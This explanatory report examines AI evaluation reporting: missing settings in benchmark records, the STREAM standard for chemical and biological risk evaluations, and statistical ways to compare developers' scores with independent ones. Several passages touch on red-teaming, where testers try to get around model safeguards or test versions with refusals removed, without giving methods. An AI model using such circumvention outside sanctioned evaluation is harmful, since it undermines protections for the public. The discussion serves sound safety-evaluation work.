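System cards from three large developers cover only a small part of published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined reporting across a much larger collection of 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. The collection over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

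Most of the data on individual results comes through Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository for evaluation results. Its software converts the output of common testing programs, such as the AI Security Institute's Inspect, into this format. The repository also includes results copied automatically from benchmark leaderboards and results that people submit directly. For each entry, the contributor records the relationship between the evaluator and the developer. Descriptions of the benchmarks and the models come from separate sources.

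The researchers then had to match model names, since the same model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. They also had to establish what each score measured. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH is ambiguous because MATH is a family of tests. Their system links this claim to accuracy on MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

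After this matching, each entry covers one model, one benchmark and one metric. The audit flags an entry as hard to reproduce if it lacks any setting on a short list. The list includes the temperature and the maximum number of tokens for every test, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run for agentic tests. It is deliberately minimal and leaves out the hardware, for instance, so an entry that passes may still lack details needed for an exact rerun.

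Of 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one item on this list. The token maximum is missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agentic entry lacks both the evaluation plan and the limits. Without the limits, readers cannot tell whether an agent scored low because it ran out of budget.

Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an independent party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings needed to rerun the evaluation, and the independent parties' entries contained 16.6%.

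Developers may disclose settings that the 0.0% figure misses, because the audit checks only the records in its collection. A setting missing there may be in a system card or an appendix that the software never read. The Opus 4.6 card, for example, states the number of trials, the effort level and the use of default sampling settings. A program that reads only a leaderboard score would miss all of this, and even one that read the card might leave the temperature blank, because "default" is not a number.

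The format of the reports may also explain part of the gap between developers and independent parties. Testing programs such as Inspect record their settings automatically, so an evaluator who submits the program's output also reports the temperature. Developers mostly publish PDFs and web pages written for people. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers' settings rarely reach the records where others could compare them, but weaker evidence of how much developers disclose overall.

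The researchers argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. This is a fair point, and it matters in practice because someone comparing fifty models will use a leaderboard or database rather than read fifty system cards to find out which temperature each developer used.

The benchmarks are also thinly documented. The audit checks each one for 28 fields, such as purpose, scoring and known limitations, and the median benchmark has 10.7% of them. Every record includes the score, but none links to a preregistered plan.

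Independent checks on the same result are rare. Among 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% have results from only one party. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the collection may be missing some second reports. The single source is usually an independent party, often a leaderboard that covers many models nobody else has tested. The developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases for agentic benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

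When more than one organisation reported on the same model, benchmark and metric, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of the 181 such groups in the collection (51.9%), the scores differ by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for disagreement between parties, 7.2%, but it covers all of the roughly 900 combinations with results from more than one party.

The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. On a 30-question test, a difference of two correct answers amounts to 6.7 points, and a single model could easily vary that much between runs. On a 2,000-question test, the same gap would almost certainly reflect a difference in the set-up. The audit therefore shows that disagreement is common where it can be checked, but not how much of it comes from settings. The 181 groups may also be unrepresentative, since organisations tend to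 repeat tests of prominent models.

### What STREAM asks of risk evaluations

Missing settings matter more in a risk evaluation, because a low score may be part of the case for releasing a model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM). Model reports are also called system cards. The first version of the standard covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

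The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance of the test to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, human or other baselines, and interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so not all 28 apply to any one test. Meeting a criterion's minimum requirement earns half a point, and meeting its fuller requirement earns a whole point. Three criteria concern elicitation.

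| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, which safeguards they had, and whether any matches the released model | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they did not try |
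| Elicitation techniques | The prompting, sampling strategy, tools and harness, and any further training | A detailed account of these, including how testers designed the prompts, the limits on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature |

McCaslin and colleagues use an invented developer to show what would earn full credit. The developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the best. It allows 16,384 tokens per answer, twice the limit in its product, and lets the model work for up to 120 seconds instead of 30. Six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, trying prompts and tools on a sample of questions and reading the transcripts for avoidable failures. For one test, they also give the model access to scientific databases and calculators.

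A reader can judge from this description whether a real attacker could do better. "Custom fine-tuning" or "strong elicitation" would not be enough, because neither phrase identifies the data, methods or effort involved. The meaning of a score also depends on the sampling strategy. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports about 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and labels the figure pass@30 (at least one success in 30 attempts). If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 14% chance of success on each attempt would score almost 99%. A reader who took the figure for an ordinary success rate would greatly overestimate the model's reliability, but it is the right figure for assessing the risk from an attacker who can try 30 times.

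In their criterion on model versions, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards, because the version without them does not always score higher. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of an earlier model, the version with safeguards did better. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training used to remove refusals may have damaged the model's performance.

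A separate criterion covers whether the developer tried other conditions and, if so, what happened. Anthropic reported that, on one automated test of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well in an experimental harness as in the company's standard one. Reporting only the standard result would have given readers a much lower estimate of the model's ability. Some of the employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model could already automate the work of an entry-level researcher if it had powerful enough software around it.

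STREAM counts only what appears in the model report. If a benchmark's creators published human experts' scores in their own paper and the developer does not repeat them, the report fails the criterion. Readers who have to assemble the evidence from several documents can easily miss something, and the developer's settings often differ from those in the original paper. The rule also avoids a problem with the Evaluation Cards audit, where a field may be missing only because nobody opened the right document, since STREAM's assessors read the whole report.

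The standard measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a poor evaluation with a weak prompt and a tiny budget, describe it fully and still get full marks. Readers would at least have enough information to see that the evaluation was poor.

### Three model reports against the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Two researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and all three researchers settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, majority vote. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The team sent its findings to the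 companies and considered their objections.

The researchers scored each benchmark in a report separately. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. These counts include criteria that a report met only in part.

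The reports had different strengths. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems that arise in virology laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores on the same test, but Google did not. Reed and colleagues combined the best treatment of each criterion from any report, and the result at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, including 8 in full. Each company could therefore improve its reports by adopting practices its competitors already use.

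None of the three reports met the criterion on elicitation techniques. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many reports contain some basic information about elicitation, but they found no full account of the procedures in any of these three. None included an example question or specified what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

OpenAI disclosed that it ran the virology test on o3 with questions that had a single correct option, but not how this format could affect a judgement about risk. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress between them. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must select every correct option and no others. When SecureBio used that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format had probably reached its limit and could no longer distinguish the two models.

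SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. But a sentence on how the easier format might affect the result would have helped readers. OpenAI included one for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

The comparison covers only one area of risk and three reports from a few months of 2025. Reed and colleagues believed that reporting was becoming more detailed, and the later Anthropic cards discussed above fit this, at least for capability tests. Reed and colleagues also accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. Their finding on elicitation is harder to dispute than the exact totals because it is the same for all three developers.

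### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Test questions on biological or chemical weapons may themselves contain dangerous information. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A harness or prompting method that took months to develop may be commercially valuable.

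*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by a member of the international AAIMES Network, which produced the best-practice guide, recommends openness by default, with more detail for some audiences than for others. The public would receive enough to understand the result, including a general description of any sensitive test questions. Governments and designated evaluation bodies could receive sensitive methods under suitable controls. Developers would receive the full findings on weaknesses in their own models so they could fix them.

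For a developer's own tests, McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation in STREAM. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of the public report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. STREAM then treats the missing details as disclosed. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for commercially valuable methods, with the independent body checking that the elicitation followed best practice and confirming this publicly.

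Attestation suits questions such as whether testers used the best available attacks on a model's safeguards, because an outside expert can inspect the attacks and answer without describing them. The value of an attestation depends on what the expert saw. In its September 2026 card, for example, Anthropic reports that METR's external testing produced findings consistent with one of the company's own risk assessments. This is useful independent evidence about the assessment's conclusion, but it does not establish that Anthropic's own tests used suitable prompts and budgets. An attestation would have to cover those settings to establish that.

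It also does little for comparisons between models. If two developers each have a statement that their elicitation followed best practice, readers still do not know whether one allowed ten times as many tokens as the other. Developers can usually publish a temperature, a token limit or a number of attempts safely, because these settings would give an attacker almost no help, and Anthropic already publishes several of them for its capability tests. Security is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak prompt or a dangerous question, but it does not explain why the token limit is missing from 95.6% of the entries in the Evaluation Cards audit, most of which have nothing to do with weapons.

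## How to compare a developer's score with an independent one

When a developer and an independent evaluator publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the gap may come from chance, different settings or a mistake in one of the tests. Reuel and colleagues found scores more than 5% apart in 94 of the 181 groups they could check, but they used a fixed threshold that didn't account for chance.

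### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI allowed for chance when it compared eight models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It chose each developer's best performer among the models released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. It took most of the developers' scores from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had published no GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed.

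To produce its own scores, Epoch AI gives every model the same prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning but contains no worked examples. It leaves the system prompt empty, uses each provider's default temperature and runs most models 16 times on the full set of questions.

For each model, Epoch AI then calculated

*z* = (*D* − *E*)/SE,

where *D* is the developer's score, *E* is Epoch AI's score and SE is the standard error of *E*. If only chance separates the two scores, *z* falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference, and Epoch AI counted a gap as significant if its p-value was below 0.05.

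| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
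| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (third party's score) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation by developers is rare and found no sign that any developer had raised a score by taking a majority vote over many answers.

### How large a gap the test could detect

A test with wide error bars finds few significant gaps, whether or not real ones exist. For GPT-5, the standard error is 2.2 points, so only a gap of more than 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.3 points would have counted as significant. A real difference would have had to be about (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.2 = 6.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If OpenAI's score had been 3 points too high, the test would have detected this only about a quarter of the time. For both Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, the threshold for significance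 is 6.3 points, and the difference needed for an 80% chance of detection is 9.0 points.

Eight separate tests are also a poor way to tell whether developers as a group report slightly high scores. Without Mistral, whose score came from a third party, six of the seven developers' scores are above Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. If Epoch AI's errors are independent from model to model, the standard error of that average is about 1.0 point, so the average gap is not distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would put at least six of seven gaps on the same side about one time in eight.

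However, the seven gaps vary less than these standard errors imply. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, but standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points should produce a standard deviation of about 2.7. Epoch AI's standard errors probably include a source of uncertainty that the developers' scores share.

### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

That shared source is the choice of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes two things that a benchmark score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

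Someone checking a developer's GPQA score needs benchmark accuracy, because both testers used the same 198 questions and any luck in their selection affects both scores equally. Estimating how well a model handles graduate-level science requires generalised accuracy, and has to allow for the possibility that these questions happen to suit the model. In its GPQA data, NIST found that the usual standard error makes intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

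The formula given earlier for repeated trials, SE² = (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*, gives a rough idea of how much this matters for GPT-5. *B* is the variance between questions and *W* the variance between attempts at the same question. For answers marked right or wrong, *B* + *W* equals 0.845 × 0.155, or about 0.131. If Epoch AI ran GPT-5 its usual 16 times, a standard error of 2.2 points implies that *B* is about 0.093 and *W* about 0.037, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

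On a fixed set of questions, the standard error of a score is √(*W*/(*kn*)), which is about 0.3 points for Epoch AI's 16 runs and about 1.4 points for a single run. If OpenAI ran the test once, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 1.4 points, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. If OpenAI also ran it 16 times, the standard error of the gap is about 0.5 points, and the same gap is probably real. Readers therefore need to know how many trials each score is based on.

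The result for the seven developers also changes if we estimate the error from the spread of the gaps themselves. The average gap of 1.1 points then has a standard error of about 0.4 and a p-value of about 0.02. Developers' scores on this test are probably slightly higher than Epoch AI's, although seven models is a small sample.

A one-point difference does not show that developers exaggerate, because they may use prompts that suit their own models better. Epoch AI also gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, even if it names the right option. Some older models therefore scored 13–15% on a test where guessing would give 25%. Recent models make fewer formatting errors, but even a few would lower Epoch AI's scores.

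### Comparing the results question by question

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for comparing two scores. Let *s* be the score on each question, averaged over trials if there were several. On *n* independent questions, the standard error of the overall score is

SE = √(Var(*s*)/*n*).

If only the overall scores *A* and *B* and their standard errors are available, the standard error of the difference is

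SE(*A* − *B*) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

If the scores on each question are available, the analyst can subtract one tester's score from the other's question by question. With *d* for these differences and *r* for the correlation between the two sets of scores, the paired standard error is

SE_paired = √(Var(*d*)/*n*) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* SE_A SE_B).

Miller developed the paired formula for comparing two models, but it also works for two tests of the same model. The two sets of scores should usually be more correlated in that case, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong whoever runs the test.

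Suppose a developer's single run gets 170 of 198 questions right and an independent run gets 162. The gap is 4.0 percentage points and the unpaired standard error is 3.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Now suppose the question-level results show that the two runs differ on only 12 questions, with the developer's run right on 10 and the independent run on 2. The paired standard error is 1.7 points, and the gap is significant. If the runs had differed on 40 questions, split 24 to 16, the totals would be the same, but the paired standard error would be 3.2 points and the gap would not be significant.

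Sixteen runs of 198 questions produce 3,168 answers, but treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes the error bars too narrow. Related questions cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Such errors seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing (2026), which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

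Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy, because this changes the model's behaviour and can change its expected score. Sampling more answers per question is safer. In his example comparing two different models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Anyone can do these calculations with existing tools. *evalci* (2026), for example, describes a Python library that applies decades-old statistical methods to question-level results. The data are harder to get. Epoch AI publishes logs of its GPQA Diamond runs that show how it scored each answer, but a paired test also needs the developer's results for each question. A list of question numbers marked right or wrong would be enough and would not reveal the questions.

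### Testing for agreement

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data do not rule out a gap of zero. They may not rule out a gap of five points either, so the result is weak evidence of agreement. In an *equivalence test*, the analyst first chooses the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way, and then claims agreement only if the data rule out a larger one. This usually means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5.

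With Epoch AI's standard errors, the interval for the difference between GPT-5's two scores runs from −2.4 to +4.8 points, so the scores agree to within 5 points. Grok 4 and Qwen 3 also meet this 5-point margin, but the other five models don't. Llama 4 Maverick's interval, for instance, extends to +7.4. All eight models would meet a margin of 7.5 points, but that margin is too loose for comparing leading models.

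With the more cautious standard error of 1.0 point, the 90% interval for the seven developers' average gap runs from −0.5 to +2.8 points. This is evidence that the developers' GPQA scores are, on average, within 3 points of Epoch AI's, though individual developers' scores may differ by more. The average supports Epoch AI's conclusion better than eight non-significant results for individual models do.

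The margins in these examples are only illustrations. In a real study, the analyst should fix the margin in advance, like the rest of the plan. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this and also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, so any difference the method reports is an error in the method. An independent evaluator could do the same check by running a model twice under identical settings before comparing their own score with the developer's.

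### Separating settings from execution

A reliable gap between the two scores still has to be explained. To look for the cause, the evaluator can run the model once with the developer's settings and once with standard ones. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Who runs the test | Developer's settings | Standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 72 | Not run |
| Independent evaluator | 70 | 61 |

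If a developer published a score of 72 and an independent evaluator published 61, the gap would be 11 points. In this example, the evaluator gets 70 when it copies the developer's settings. The settings therefore account for 9 points of the gap, and differences in how the two parties carried out the same plan account for the other 2. The developer's score is nearly reproducible, and the main question is which settings are closer to the intended use.

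The execution gap includes the effects of chance, software faults and differences in how companies host the model. It also includes the effect of any setting the developer did not disclose, because the evaluator can't copy it. Incomplete disclosure therefore makes the execution gap look larger and the settings gap smaller. If the benchmark has 500 tasks and each test is a single run, the unpaired standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so the 2-point gap could be chance but the 9-point gap probably is not.

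The empty cell, the developer's score with standard settings, matters if the effects of settings and execution do not add up. If that score would be 63, switching to standard settings lowers the score by 9 points whoever runs the test. If it would be 66, the switch lowers the developer's score by only 6 points, and execution accounts for the other 5. This could happen if the developer's engineers fixed problems in the standard harness that the evaluator missed. Without this fourth result, the split of 9 points for settings and 2 for execution depends on the order in which the analyst changes the two factors. With it, the analyst can report both splits or average them, which in the second case gives 7.5 points for settings and 3.5 for execution.

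A *generalised linear mixed model*, the method that Keller and colleagues recommend for benchmark results, could use the question-level data from all four cells at once. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *θ*, each question *j* has a difficulty *δ*_j, and the probability *p* of a correct answer satisfies

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*_j.

To study a gap between the two scores, an analyst could add *aR* + *bS* + *cRS* to the right-hand side, where *R* is 1 if the developer ran the test and 0 if the independent evaluator did, and *S* is 1 if the test used the developer's settings and 0 if it used standard ones. Then *a* is the effect of having the developer run the test under standard settings, *b* is the effect of using the developer's settings when the evaluator runs it, and *c* is how much the effect of the settings changes when the developer runs it instead.

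Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. When the assumptions were sound, the method gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging but narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. It can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. NIST gives the example of two groups of tasks, on each of which the tested language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. The logic problems were more alike in difficulty, but the language models were less consistent on each one, so changing the random seed would matter more for a score on these problems. Mixed models require more assumptions than simple averaging, for instance about how difficulty varies across questions,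 and a badly specified mixed model can give misleading results.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has published part of such a two-by-two comparison. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the Chinese company that made the model. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. This difference is the effect of changing one setting while keeping the same evaluator. It is larger than the differences between the five models in CAISI's results for one of the tests, OTIS-AIME, where scores ranged from 97.1% to 100%.

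CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, so the execution gap on those tests was small. This suggests that a mathematics score obtained without Z.ai's prompt would have been lower because the prompt was missing, not because CAISI ran the model badly.

### Why some agreement is built in

CAISI reproduced those scores to check its own set-up, since a fault in the installation could have lowered every result. It had downloaded the model's weights and run them on its own servers, at a reduced numerical precision that Z.ai also appears to use for its customers. The International Network's guide recommends checking a set-up against developers' scores in this way.

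Checking an evaluation against the developer's score is sensible, but it means the two scores are no longer independent. Suppose an evaluator's first GPQA result is 8 points below the developer's. The evaluator looks for a fault, finds that the software has been cutting off long answers, fixes it and comes within 2 points. The correction is right, but if the first result had matched the developer's score, the evaluator would probably not have looked for a fault, even if one fault had been lowering the score and another raising it. Evaluators who check their work this way will publish fewer disagreements than they first found, so a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

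Shared settings also limit what a comparison can show. For both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the developer's recommended temperature, system prompt, output limit and reasoning settings. Its results show that another organisation can get the same score by following the developer's instructions, but they don't show what the model would score under independently chosen settings.

An evaluator can preserve some independence by recording the first complete result before comparing it with the developer's, then publishing that result and any correction. The comparison also helps explain later disagreements. If the evaluator's installation reproduces the developer's GPQA score but scores much lower than the developer's on a coding test, the gap is less likely to come from a general fault in how the evaluator hosts the model.

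Epoch AI does not seem to discard results that disagree with developers'. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report their prompts and temperatures. This model is not in the eight-model comparison, which includes only Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic. A sample of one model per developer can easily miss large gaps like this one.

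### More pairs of scores

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models provide further pairs of developer and independent scores. NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K2 Thinking, lists benchmark scores for it that match the ones its developer, Moonshot AI, reported. Moonshot states in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* that it obtained all its results at the reduced precision for which it had trained the model, so testing at a higher precision does not explain its scores. The developer's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro below come from a table by Codesota (2026), a site that collects results from AI papers.

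| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA | 84.5 | 83.8 | +0.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, MMLU-Pro | 84.6 | 89.3 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 56.2 | +15.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 90.4 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 73.6 | +7.0 |

The GPQA scores agree closely, although CAISI (2026) had used GPQA to check its set-up for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, CAISI's score is almost 5 points higher than the developer's, so independent scores are not always lower. CAISI also measured GPT-5 at 86.9% on GPQA and DeepSeek R1 at 72.6%. Both are slightly above the developers' own scores and above Epoch AI's, which is further evidence that developers do not greatly overestimate their models' scores on this test.

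The gaps on SWE-bench Verified are much larger. Chance does not plausibly explain the 15-point gap for Kimi K2 Thinking, because the unpaired standard error is about 3 points even if each party ran the test only once. The DeepSeek gap is about two standard errors, so it is only just significant. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. Different settings would then explain most of the gap, but CAISI has not published a run with either developer's full set-up, so the size of each effect is unknown.

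Two scores may also differ because they are defined differently. In its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI describes its results as the percentage of tasks solved. In its July report on GLM-5.2, it describes the SWE-bench Verified score as the percentage of relevant test cases passed, which would give partial credit for an incomplete repair. DeepSeek's score is about 74% in both reports, so CAISI probably changed only the description. An analyst should still check how each score is defined before attributing a gap to the harness.

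Comparing pairs of scores like these also cannot show whether a developer's choice of benchmarks gives too favourable a picture, even if every score is reproducible. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On a wider set of tests, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which included unpublished ones, it looked about as capable as GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

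### Why agreement on GPQA may not carry over to agents

Epoch AI warns that its GPQA results may not generalise to other benchmarks. They are least likely to generalise to agentic tests, because two testers can differ on many more settings. Epoch AI reported a harness effect of up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, which is roughly the size of the gap between Moonshot AI's result and CAISI's.

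A small difference between set-ups can also become a large difference in scores on agentic tasks, because mistakes accumulate over many steps in a way they don't when a question is answered in one reply. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any error ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 61% of the time. If a slightly worse harness lowers the rate per step to 98.5%, the agent completes the task only 47% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

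High scores can also hide the effect of different settings. If a model answers 90% of GPQA questions correctly, better settings can add at most 10 points, and the model may be unable to answer some of the remaining questions under any settings. If it scores 60% on a coding test, a better harness has more room to raise the score. Close agreement between the developer's score and the independent one near the top of an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the two would agree on a harder test.

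### Joint testing exercises

Several institutes could in principle test the same model under the same plan and compare their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran a pilot of this kind in November 2024. Its members debugged code together and discussed the preliminary results. The first lesson they drew was that small differences in method can have a large impact. Debugging together helps testers find such differences, but it also makes their final results less independent, as does checking against a developer's score.

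Later exercises focused on improving methods. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes it as an effort to make evaluations work better in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations in that exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

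Another part of the third exercise tested agents' safeguards in several languages. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in its summary that agents passed about 40% of the English tests, slightly more than in other languages overall. This difference did not hold for every model or type of risk, and the institute treats the findings as indicative because the dataset was small. It also recommends that human graders record details beyond pass or fail, such as whether the agent's reasoning was consistent, so that a lack of ability is not mistaken for a safety problem.

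In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together and published one shared set of results rather than separate scores. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also includes an older model, GLM-5.2. It scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

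The difference is almost three times that standard error, which would normally suggest a change in the set-up. But ExploitBench awards up to 16 marks for each flaw, and an attack that earns the later marks has usually earned the earlier ones too. If the standard error was calculated as if these marks were independent, it is too small, and the difference could still be due to chance. To find out, each institute could run GLM-5.2 under both set-ups and compare the results flaw by flaw.

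## Experiments that change the harness, prompt, provider or hardware

When two organisations publish different scores for the same model, their set-ups usually differ in several ways at once. An experiment can isolate the effect of one difference by keeping the model and tasks the same and changing only that part of the set-up, such as the wording of the prompt or the amount of memory on the test machine. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2026 and measured effects ranging from less than one point to more than 70 points.

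### Prompts and default settings

Epoch AI compared public versions of GPQA Diamond from four software libraries with different defaults. EleutherAI's library sets the temperature to 0 and includes an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's simple-evals uses 0.5, specifies the format of the last line and sends different system prompts to different models. OpenAI's gpt-oss code uses 1.0 and a prompt that requests only the letter of the answer. Groq's openbench uses 0.5 and almost the same wording as simple-evals, but omits the instruction to think step by step.

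Epoch AI then ran one open model, gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of the same code varied about as much. With 198 questions and a success rate of 77%, a single run has a standard error of 3 points, so a spread of 6 points across several settings is unsurprising.

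This result doesn't rule out a real effect of a few points. CAISI found one in its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, where scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's prompt. Epoch AI says that older models were more sensitive to the prompt on simple tests, and that prompts can still matter a great deal in agentic tests.

### Hosting companies and interfaces

Any company with suitable hardware can host a model whose weights are public. Epoch AI ran five such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaged four runs for each, and found that every model's score varied by host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through Together and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, based on Epoch AI's chart of 15 hosts. Chance cannot explain a gap of 40 points, because the standard error of each average is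 at most about 3.5 points.

Most of the causes Epoch AI identified are faults in the service. Some hosts rejected requests because too many arrived at once, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, so the lowest scores probably reflect failed requests more than scientific mistakes by the model. For its regular benchmark results, Epoch AI clears such errors before reporting a score. A tester who skipped this step could publish a score that had little to do with the model's ability.

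Other faults are harder to notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, did not send Amazon Bedrock the correct reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester would have seen no error message indicating that the "high" result was wrong. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent evaluators, who want to test new models as soon as possible.

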